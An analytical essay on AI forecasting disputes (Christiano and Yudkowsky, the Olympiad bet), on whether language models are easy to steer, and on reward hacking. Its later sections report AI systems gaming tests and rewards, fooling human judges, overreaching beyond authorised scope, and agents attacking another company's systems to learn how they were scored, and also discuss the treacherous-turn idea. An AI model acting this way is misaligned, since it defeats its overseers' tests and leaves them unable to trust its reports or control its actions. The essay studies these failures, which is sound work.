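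Yudkowsky credits Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and went on to lead Anthropic, with predicting that simply making networks bigger would be enough to produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, even though the gains might have stopped. Yudkowsky said this was some evidence for Amodei's view, and for Christiano's, which seemed close to it, but it didn't persuade him that the same design would scale all the way to human ability. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it matched humans, Yudkowsky said that nothing much came to mind.

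The curve measures error in predicting text, not the abilities people care about. Some of those abilities seemed to appear abruptly, with small models failing almost completely at a task that somewhat larger ones could do. In 2022 researchers began calling these emergent abilities, a term unrelated to emergent misalignment. The next year other researchers argued that many of the jumps came from how people had measured the abilities.

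Steady progress can look like a sudden jump, depending on how it is graded. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and a grader gives credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves about 1 percent of the problems. At 90 percent it solves about 12 percent, at 95 percent about 36 percent, and at 99 percent about 82 percent. Someone looking only at finished problems would see almost no progress and then a leap, but a grader who gave marks for each step would see steady improvement.

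This explains the jump, but the jump still matters. When one wrong line crashes a long computer program, what matters is whether the finished program works. An optimist can say that someone who tracks the steps will see the ability coming, and a pessimist can reply that somebody has to know in advance which steps to track. Publishing forecasts of when particular abilities will appear, then checking whether they were right, would settle this.

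"Smooth" is also ambiguous, because a curve with no gaps can still speed up. If some measure doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years. If the doubling time then falls to four months, it grows 64-fold in the next two. The graph would show no sudden jump, but a forecast based on the old rate would be too low by a factor of eight.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

In late 2021 MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a series of conversations about how AI would develop. In several of them Yudkowsky argued with Christiano, whose 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds" had made the case for gradual change. Christiano thought AI would develop much as aircraft, semiconductors and solar panels had, with weak versions first, then investment, then steady improvement. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that AI would be like nuclear weapons. He pointed out that even the atomic bomb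 took years and a great deal of money, and was built by a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

Christiano proposed asking how long an AI would need, if left to improve itself, to far outstrip humanity. He thought an AI that could do it in two hours would obviously come after one that could do it in two years, and Yudkowsky agreed. But Christiano thought the gap between the two would last for years, with the time needed perhaps halving each year, while Yudkowsky thought the two-hour AI might arrive before the two-year AI had finished.

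Much of the argument was about Go. Yudkowsky said that gradualists had been surprised when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated. AlphaZero, a later program, was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, which put DeepMind eleven years ahead of the trend. He lowered this to about ten to account for extra hardware and a flaw in the ratings.

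Christiano's explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before. He thought jumps happen in neglected areas, and that progress becomes more regular once a technology attracts a lot of investment. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always look back and find a measure that makes an event look predictable. This is a good objection to graphs drawn afterwards, but Christiano's Go trend came from 2014, before AlphaGo. DeepMind then beat that trend by a decade, which supports Yudkowsky's general view that jumps happen but doesn't add to his record as a forecaster, because by his own account he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

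Christiano wanted to bet on something that hadn't happened yet. He offered to let Yudkowsky choose from benchmark scores, machine translation, investment, company valuations and much else. Yudkowsky found it hard to choose because he expected business as usual until the world abruptly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth until that growth ended the world smoothly. Both would forecast the next few years by extending current trend lines. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim in five years that the world had turned out as he said. This seems right, and it applies to Christiano too, because an outcome both men would have predicted favours neither of them.

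Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Another was somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on the economy but said he didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. Such a bet would also be strange, since Yudkowsky could hardly win it until shortly before the end of the world.

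### The Olympiad wager

They eventually found one disagreement that would resolve in time, over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best secondary-school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. The AI had to exist before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and be able to win gold at that Olympiad. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky 16 percent.

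An AI did reach the standard in July 2025. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both achieved gold-medal performance. Google had entered officially and had its result certified, while OpenAI had tried the problems on its own. OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42, according to a post by the researcher Alexander Wei in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Wei added that in 2021 he had predicted that AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a common test of mathematical problem solving, by July 2025, and had thought everyone else's forecasts were too optimistic.

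The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. In the discussion of the betting question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that the AI had to be from before the contest. The question later resolved yes, according to a comment on Christiano's post, which also says that he confirmed it.

The likelihood ratio is 16 / 8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had said beforehand that this would be worth one bit of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 / 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Someone who initially trusted the two equally would have moved to 67 to 33 for Yudkowsky after a gold medal, but only to 52 to 48 for Christiano without one. A commenter who had put 30 percent on gold, and explained it as "just an intuition",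 did better than either of them.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff would rise from 30 percent to perhaps 50 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He thought a win would suggest that progress depends more on how hard engineers try than on gradual scaling.

The result probably shouldn't move anyone else that far. Christiano said the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and companies had put little money into proving theorems, so a surprise there is weak evidence about progress in crowded fields. In a comment on Jotto999's post, Christiano said he expected the result to be "mostly noise". One of his readers guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent. If so, the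 gold medal was as much a success for ordinary opinion in the field as for Yudkowsky.

The medal also depended on which problems happened to be on the exam. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both systems solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold. None of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any AI had solved. Christiano had foreseen this possibility in 2022, when he gave an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. Under his rules that was usually problem six, which neither system solved.

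Even a large surprise about the date wouldn't have been a jump in the sense the two men were arguing about. AI improved at mathematics much faster than Christiano or Wei expected, but DeepMind had announced silver-medal performance in July 2024, a year before the gold.

### From smooth progress to safety

Optimists who point to smooth progress usually use it to argue that trouble will appear early, while it is still small enough to fix. Christiano defended smoothness at length but didn't draw this conclusion. He told Yudkowsky that the basic reason to fear AI had almost nothing to do with how fast it arrives. In his view, a bioengineering disaster would require someone both malicious and competent, whereas people will have to make a deliberate effort to avoid an AI disaster. Reported figures for Hanson's estimate of doom range from under 1 percent to about 30 percent, partly because the people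 reporting them mean different things by doom.

The more dangerous someone thinks a gradual takeoff would be, the less they should be reassured by evidence of gradual progress. To use invented numbers, suppose they give a sudden takeoff a probability of 30 percent, and catastrophe a probability of 80 percent if takeoff is sudden and 20 percent if it is gradual. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 38 percent, and it would fall to 20 percent if they became certain that progress would be gradual. If they instead thought a gradual takeoff had a 60 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, their overall probability would start at 66 percent, and the same certainty would lower it only to 60 percent.

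Gradual progress can also leave very little time. Christiano described a case in which AI output doubles once a year for several years while humans do the research. Then AI takes over the research, and the next doubling takes six months and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, every remaining doubling would fit within a year, though some physical limit would eventually stop this. Christiano thought this pure version unlikely, since humans and AI working together should beat AI alone for some time, but he considered it coherent. Progress in this case is continuous, but an optimist who was counting on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe would have only a few months per generation.

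Yudkowsky doubts the optimists because he thinks steady improvement in a technology can produce sudden effects. In his view, a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations is worth almost nothing because nobody can let it drive alone, and someone with 95 percent of what it takes to invent a self-replicating organism gets less than 10 percent of the impact. Ngo answered that people will do whatever the AI can't, as a driver does in a car that mostly steers itself. This would spread the effects out over time, at least for as long as companies keep people involved and those people can keep up.

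Both sides also appeal to human evolution. Yudkowsky argues that if intelligence only required a bigger brain, it should have evolved long before humans. Elephants, for example, have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He infers that our ancestors acquired better mental machinery, after which larger brains suddenly became worth having. Christiano replies that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and that brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds long before humans appeared. He thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. Both are explaining facts that were already known, so neither can claim a prediction, and they also dispute the further assumptions needed to apply the analogy to AI.

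Smooth progress so far is weak evidence against a late, sharp break. Suppose the probability of ten years of steady progress is 0.80 if the late-break hypothesis is true, because the break might have come already, and 0.95 if there is no break. The likelihood ratio is about 0.84, so someone who initially gave a late break a 20 percent chance would lower that to about 17 percent. An eleventh steady year would add very little, since on the late-break hypothesis the danger comes when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

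Christiano and Yudkowsky made different predictions about the economy before AI takes over the job of improving AI. Christiano guessed that by then, producing and researching computer hardware and software will account for 10 to 20 percent of the economy. Yudkowsky expects AI to have little effect on the economy until it is powerful enough to bypass the economy altogether. If the share rose that high while humans were still plainly directing AI, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about a central part of his account of how fast AI progresses, but Christiano would still be worried about alignment.

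## How easily language models are steered

People can already get language models to do roughly what they mean. This gives optimists more direct evidence on whether training will make AI safe than measurements of how fast AI improves, which can't settle the question. For example, a chatbot asked to shorten a letter returns a shorter letter rather than a blank page, even though a blank page would be shorter still. Steerability is how readily training and instructions produce this kind of behaviour. In 2023, language models' steerability started a long argument about whether MIRI's researchers had expected it to be difficult to achieve.

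Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, followed people's intentions better than MIRI's older writings would have led a reader to expect. He thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore conclude that alignment was easier than they had believed. He did not claim that anyone had solved alignment, or that MIRI had expected AI to be too stupid to understand what people value.

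### The wish and the broom

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" imagines a device that grants wishes literally. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. The device throws her out. You also wanted her alive and unhurt but didn't say so, and if you had, you would still have left out other things you care about. Yudkowsky concludes that a full description of what a person wants is finite but long, and that nobody can reduce it to something simple like happiness.

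In a 2017 talk, Soares told a similar story from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI. Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about, such as a dry floor. An AI that maximises the probability of a full cauldron also has no reason to stop, because it can always raise that probability slightly by adding water or guarding the cauldron against anyone who might empty it.

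Such stories might support three different claims, which people in the dispute often treated as one. An AI might fail to understand what people value. It might understand but give no usable statement of those values, because it lies or stays silent. Or it might state the values accurately and still not act on them.

MIRI's researchers wrote that a superintelligence could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as they intended. Soares made this point in the abstract of a 2016 paper on value learning. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares it to people using contraceptives even though they know that sex evolved for reproduction.

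They did say it would be hard to get a usable statement. In the same 2016 paper, which Barnett quotes, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". The 2017 agenda called it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment problems, had a page about an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. According to the page, such a function would probably solve the whole problem of identifying value. As of 2017, every formal proposal for getting a machine to work it out had failed as soon as someone examined it.

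Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant that no set of training examples could fully specify what counts as good, because the future will contain borderline cases nobody has imagined.

The 2017 agenda did, however, suggest roughly the approach that developers later used. It proposed that a system might learn values from examples, as a system can learn to identify cats in pictures even though nobody can write a rule that does so. So MIRI thought that writing values by hand was hopeless and that learning them was an unsolved research problem.

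They also said it would be hard to get an AI to act on the right values. Soares said in his talk that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's search for the best action to what that process had learned. Barnett thinks this is the clearest evidence that MIRI once considered both parts hard.

### The genie that knows

MIRI's defenders often answer with the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care", the title of an essay by Bensinger. People now mostly use it to mean that an AI could know what its makers want and still have a different goal. According to Barnett, Bensinger was making a narrower point. In the essay, programmers write a goal into an AI that is still too primitive to understand them. The AI later becomes intelligent enough to know what they meant, but it keeps pursuing the goal they wrote because it doesn't care what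 they meant. The programmers can't solve this by telling it to become friendly once it understands friendliness, because they would have to write that instruction in code too.

Developers of language models have partly avoided this trap. A network that has learned from text represents ideas such as friendliness before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way. The programmers in Bensinger's essay had to specify the goal before the machine had any concepts they could refer to. A developer today can write "be honest" and rely on the model having learned what the words mean, though that doesn't guarantee training will make it honest.

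### What GPT-4 could do

Barnett said that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended, even when his literal words meant something else. He also said it could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as accurately as an average person, and he stressed that people could read these judgements. He thought they would soon be able to ask a model that handled both images and text whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement.

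GPT-4 showed that getting a usable statement of ordinary human values was much easier than the 2017 agenda suggests. It also gave some evidence about how AIs act, since it carried out instructions as well as discussing them. Readers often missed this second point, and a year later Barnett restated his argument to emphasise it. He recalls that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to pursue whatever goal its makers gave it so literally that the results would be destructive, but language models don't usually behave this way.

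He relied on what anyone could see by using GPT-4, and he gave no error rate. This evidence is enough to show that a model rarely treats a request the way the broom did, but it can't show how the model would behave in situations nobody has tried.

### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting which answers people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because it is hard to get any chosen goal into an AI's preferences, and harder when the goal has a great many details than when a single bit could express it. In his view, it doesn't help much that the AI can already recite the details. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build it but don't remove the obstacle to building it.

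He also said that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4, so its older essays weren't worded to prevent this misunderstanding. He wished someone had archived his old conversations, because he thought they would show him distinguishing prediction from preference many times. Without that archive, outsiders can credit him only with what he and his colleagues published. The 2016 abstract and the 2017 agenda do make the distinction.

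Soares said that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding something that would still be worth having after a powerful AI had pursued it as far as possible, rather than knowing that you should call for help when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought a person's answers to moral dilemmas contain little information about what that something would be. He also estimated that choosing a good goal is under 20 percent of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest is how to point an AI at any chosen goal at all. He recalls telling people at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. If he remembers correctly, he made a correct advance prediction.

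Bensinger conceded the most. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general scientific ability. He agreed that this was a reason to change some of their models of AI, but denied that it made alignment look much easier. For that, he said, the language ability would have to help with some specific part of the problem. He compared asking GPT-4 what is good to writing a very short program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers. Nobody thinks the program solves any of alignment, he argued, and he didn't see why GPT-4 was different.

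Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the broom example, said MIRI meant it as a toy problem for mathematicians, not as a forecast of how well a real machine would carry water. Nobody could write down a simple formal description of an agent that would fill a cauldron without side effects and then stop, even though the task sounds easy. MIRI hoped someone would find this annoying enough to solve the problem.

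### Barnett's answers

Barnett complained that all three had answered a claim he explicitly rejected, that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. His own claim was that MIRI had expected it to be hard to get an explicit function for judging outcomes. When Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem, Barnett quoted the Arbital page saying that such a function would probably solve the whole problem.

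He also rejected the idea that the judgement has to be far better than a human's. In the wish essay, the missing information is what the wisher would say about each outcome, which is already in the wisher's head. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't asking for perfect agreement with human values, only for an AI that wouldn't kill literally everyone. He has also said he would rather see people enhance human intelligence than build a new kind of mind, and enhanced humans wouldn't start with superhuman moral judgement. Barnett asked whether MIRI thought a very moral person who gained godlike power would destroy the world. Matthew Gray, another participant, said "probably yes", since being a good neighbour is poor preparation for absolute power. Bensinger instead said he would be satisfied with an AI that did one limited engineering job and then shut itself down. He thought that goal was much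 simpler than all of human values, but still too complex for anyone to instil reliably.

Barnett's use for the value function is a better answer to the telephone comparison. Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett was proposing to have one model judge outcomes and then train another model on its judgements. Barnett said that this was basically the idea, with many caveats, and thought it more likely than not to work to his satisfaction. Such a judge is useful because it can grade millions of attempts, which no person on the telephone could do. Anthropic had already described a similar method in December 2022, in which a model was trained partly on another model's judgements of which answers best followed a written list of principles.

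As Barnett said, the plan assumes that someone solves inner alignment, which means making the trained system pursue what its training rewarded. Kokotajlo suspected that this assumption contained most of the original problem. The trained system might aim for good outcomes, for outcomes that the judge would call good, or just for a high score from the judge by any means. All three aims would lead to the same behaviour in ordinary cases.

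### Whether MIRI changed its position

MIRI's papers from 2016 and 2017 clearly separate knowing what people intend from being motivated to do it. They were published years before GPT-4, so critics are wrong to call the distinction an excuse invented afterwards to explain the model away.

The claim that action was always nearly the whole difficulty has much weaker support. It doesn't fit Soares's 2017 talk or Yudkowsky's remark about communication, and the agenda devoted a good deal of attention to learning values. Yudkowsky overstated the point when he wrote in his reply that MIRI is "always in every instance" talking about preferences and not predictions. A reviewer of Barnett's post, writing a year later, thought that the whole field had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023 and that people were reluctant to notice. The reviewer recalled that in 2007 the obvious way to get a usable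 statement of human values was to ask a superintelligence, which would kill everyone before answering.

An exchange from 2010 supports the reviewer. Someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. He replied "Well said" and hoped to remember the line. If he agreed with it, he expected AI to understand language only just before it became overwhelmingly powerful, too late for that ability to be used for alignment. Barnett suspects that this expectation is why specifying values looked so hard, and Bensinger's concession amounts to admitting that the expectation was wrong.

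But Barnett also makes GPT-4 sound closer to what MIRI wanted than it was. The function described on the Arbital page has to be right about everything a superintelligence could bring about, whereas Barnett's only has to be about as good as a person. GPT-4 made a lot of progress towards Barnett's standard and much less towards Arbital's. Soares conceded a little more than his colleagues, saying that language models had removed one argument for pessimism, which was that an AI would have barely encountered humanity and so would find it completely foreign.

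### A good judge and a powerful search

Several people in the discussion thought the more serious problem was that GPT-4's judgements are only a proxy for human values, because they reflect what people would approve of when asked. Such a proxy can work well in normal use but fail when a powerful AI searches for whatever scores highest on it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model judges plans as well as a sensible person does, except that one plan in 10,000 is terrible but gets the highest possible score. Someone who asks about a single plan will almost never encounter this error. But an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan is more likely to choose a terrible one the more plans it searches, even though the model's judgment is no less accurate. The chance is about 1 percent with 100 plans, 63 percent with 10,000, and nearly 100 percent with 100,000.

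Barnett accepts that strange errors might appear when an AI pushes a human-level statement of values to an extreme. He hopes that by then people would have millions of well-aligned AIs of roughly human ability to help with the problem. That hope depends on the optimists' claim about pace.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in the discussion that as a model learns more about the world, specifying any goal takes less extra information, whether the goal is human values or something nobody wants. A model's good answers to ethical questions don't show that the wanted goal has become easier to specify relative to its rivals, which is the comparison that matters. He added that language models might have taught people something about a goal of pure prediction, which could be simpler than either human values or a hidden long-term plan.

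In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) says he once gave a 5 to 10 percent probability to a threat in which training a model purely to predict text produces an agent with goals of its own. He has since lowered it to between 1 and 5 percent because models trained this way have remained predictors even at much larger scale. Going by the midpoints of these ranges, he treated this evidence as about 0.38 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. But he never thought most of the danger came from this threat, so the evidence leaves his main worries in place.

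### Did optimists see it coming?

Optimists have little record of predicting in advance that language models would be easy to steer. Researchers had been training models with human feedback for some years before GPT-4. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. After that, nobody could get much credit for predicting that ordinary training would make language models more helpful.

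The best early account of the optimists' mechanism that I know of came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who described in August 2020 how AI might turn out aligned "by default". A model trained to predict the world might learn human values as a concept because the concept is useful for prediction, and further training on examples might then tie the model's behaviour to that concept. Wentworth gave this only about a 10 percent chance of working for advanced AI. His account resembles what happened with chatbots, but his estimate was for a much harder case that nobody has tested.

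Quintin Pope, a prominent optimist, published a reply to Yudkowsky in March 2023. He expected that future advances in AI would not "completely break" existing alignment techniques. Later that year, he and Nora Belrose argued in an essay that AI is easy to control, partly because developers can inspect and adjust every weight in a network, which nobody can do to a brain. They also expected models to learn human values early, before becoming dangerous. ChatGPT had been public for months before either essay appeared, so Pope and Belrose were explaining the steerability of existing models after the fact. They did predict that steerability would last, but Pope's "completely break" is a weak test, since a technique could be badly damaged and still pass it.

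People who were worried about AI also produced much of the practical success. Solomon counts control as an empirical success, and Christiano helped develop the method that made chatbots controllable while thinking that misaligned AI was a serious danger. The method's success supports the optimists' claim about training regardless of who invented it, but it doesn't show that optimists foresaw that success.

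Barnett and Soares each made a prediction that somebody could still check. Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, but Soares said he didn't disagree, so a win for Barnett wouldn't have favoured either view. When Barnett pressed him for a test, Soares said he didn't expect the next models to invent the indirect methods that alignment researchers have since proposed for deciding what a superintelligence should do, if those models trained only on text from before 1990. He thought even this test would be only loosely related to the ability he cared about.

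### Good behaviour before a treacherous turn

Some pessimists had predicted that weak systems would behave well. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined years in which AI became safer as it became smarter. People would conclude that intelligence makes AI safe, and a still more capable system would pass all their careful tests. It would then turn against them, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

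Barnett answered that this fits only if today's models are pretending to be helpful while they wait for power, and he saw no sign of that. Kokotajlo pointed out that Bostrom's account also covers an AI that isn't pretending. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy would behave well until it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Kokotajlo thought GPT-4 might be like this, with values that were nearly right but wouldn't stay harmless in a far more capable system. He wasn't confident of this, and he didn't think Barnett should be confident of the opposite.

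How much GPT-4's good behaviour counts against the pessimist hypothesis depends on what pessimists expected. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 20 percent and thinks optimists would have given the good behaviour a probability of 0.95. If they read the broom story as a forecast about early general AI, they might think pessimists would have given it only 0.30. Their probability for pessimism should then fall to about 7 percent. If they think pessimists expected what Bostrom described, they might use 0.85, and it should fall only to about 18 percent. The second reading is closer to MIRI's texts, which are mostly about systems smarter than humans. But none of these pessimists published a probability for how a system like GPT-4 would behave, so they can't fairly insist on the reading that lowers the probability of their hypothesis least.

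Language models made Kokotajlo more hopeful about the technical problem, though they accounted for less than half of his change of mind. He said nobody had known whether AI would learn to pursue goals or learn about the world first. Language models learned about the world first, which gives researchers time to study them and lets weaker models help supervise stronger ones. His overall probability of doom stayed above 50 percent, partly because he had come to expect powerful AI sooner and less cooperation among the people building it.

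### Models that act for longer

Kokotajlo's main doubt was about agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, and he said GPT-4 was only a tiny bit like one. Barnett agreed, and predicted that models would become much more agentic over the next few years while remaining roughly as willing to accept correction and shutdown. He expected this to hold for models using 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power. This is a much better prediction than anything about GPT-4 itself, because later models could clearly contradict it. Barnett later co-founded the company Mechanize, which has claimed that models became more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

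In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent leaves its scope when it does something it has no permission to do, even while working on its assigned task. The reported failure is some evidence against Barnett's prediction. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders could compare the model's rate of violations with that of earlier models on the same tests, because a model that acts for longer has more chances to go wrong.

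How reliable an agent must be also depends on how much it is used. If an agent stays within its scope on 99.9 percent of tasks, a person who gives it one task a day will see a violation about once every three years, while a company that runs a million tasks a day will see about 1,000 daily. A new model could therefore be easier to steer than GPT-4 and still be unfit to release.

Both sides can explain what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Pessimists will say that ordinary training failed to give a very capable agent the limits its developers intended, while optimists will say that testing found the fault and the company kept the model from the public, which is how correction is supposed to work. Whether OpenAI can repair the fault is more informative. If further training keeps the model within its scope, including in tests unlike those used in training, the optimists will have a success with an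 agent much more capable than GPT-4. If the violations become rarer only in situations OpenAI trained on, the pessimists' claim about unintended goals will look stronger.

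## Reward hacking, from games to the incidents of 2026

Language models usually do what people mean, but many cheat when a test gives them the chance. This cheating, called reward hacking, also happens in training. Pessimists treat it as one of their clearest successes, although engineers encountered it decades before chatbots existed. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

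### How a score comes apart from its purpose

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

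An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and passes 20 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 200 points. In the lagoon, three targets reappear every 10 seconds, so 100 seconds of circling earns 300 points. The agent starts by steering more or less at random, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever raised its score, whether or not that helps it finish the race. Once the agent happens to enter the lagoon, further training makes it circle more, because circling earns more points per second than racing.

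The points were a proxy for finishing the race, and they worked well enough for human players, who wanted to finish anyway. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect for language models in 2022. They let one large model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then looked for answers that the imitations scored highly. When they did this by picking the best of many answers, the large model's score roughly followed the formula

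true score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would normally write, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score rises to 2.5 when d is 5, then falls back to zero when d is 10. The imitation's score keeps rising the whole time, so a developer who watches only that score won't know when to stop.

### Who predicted it

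The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people use a machine they can't easily interrupt, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. By the 1990s researchers had examples. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They had rewarded it for riding towards a goal but hadn't penalised it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point.

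The next year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add bonuses for progress without causing this problem. A safe bonus has the form

bonus = γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position)

where Φ is any measure of progress and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, a boat that returns to where it started has collected bonuses that add up to zero, so it gains nothing by circling. But the result guarantees only that the bonuses don't change which behaviour is best under the original reward. If the original reward is a poor proxy, as the points in CoastRunners were, the agent can still exploit it.

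The best-known forecast is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, Schulman and two colleagues published in June 2016, some months before OpenAI described the boat race. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, and so learns to close its eyes. They also predicted that a more complex agent with more strategies available is more likely to find a workable hack, just as longer programs have more bugs. This prediction was riskier, because it would have been wrong if more capable systems had understood their tasks well enough to stop cheating.

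In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began publishing a list of reward hacking cases, and by 2020 it had about 60. In one, a program learned to pause Tetris indefinitely just before it would have lost. The list shows that reward hacking occurs across many methods and tasks. It can't show how often, because it doesn't count the systems that worked as intended.

People predicted reward hacking well in advance, but most of them weren't pessimists in the sense used here. Ng and the bicycle researchers were doing ordinary machine learning, and an optimist could read their papers and expect the same failures. The fact that AI systems exploit bad scoring therefore has, by itself, a likelihood ratio close to 1.

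Optimists can still claim that people will find and fix each flaw. OpenAI's post about the boat suggested replacing the simple score with human demonstrations and feedback. But in the 2017 human-feedback experiments that produced the backflip, one simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the ball. No prominent optimist seems to have predicted that cheating would disappear, but anyone who thought models would become safer as they understood instructions better had some reason to expect less cheating.

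### Cheating by frontier models

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated. It cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on one set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 (about 30 percent) on a set of AI research tasks. METR thought the difference might be partly because the scoring code was visible to o3 in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether behaviour like this fitted the user's intentions, its answer was no all ten times, so the cheating wasn't simply a misunderstanding of what people wanted.

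Later that year Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini tested models on ImpossibleBench, their benchmark of programming problems whose automatic tests are made to contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by cheating, and GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the problems in one version. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated.

These rates range from under 1 percent to 76 percent because the tests differ in how easy cheating is and whether a model can succeed honestly. Nobody seems to have run the same test on every generation of models since 2016, so the figures can't show whether more capable models cheat more often.

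Cheating also makes it harder to measure progress. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust. The second is about 24 times the first, which would be about a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months. An optimist who relies on smooth trends for early warning has to decide which figure to use.

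METR (2026) also reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. This category is broader than reward hacking, since an agent can overreach while honestly trying to finish the task.

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack gives some evidence about where this behavior comes from. OpenAI went back over millions of training and test runs, using other models to read the reasoning its models had written out. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a perfect match. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased during training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack. The company says it has fixed the vast majority of the hacks it has seen, but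 that reward hacking is present in all current frontier language models.

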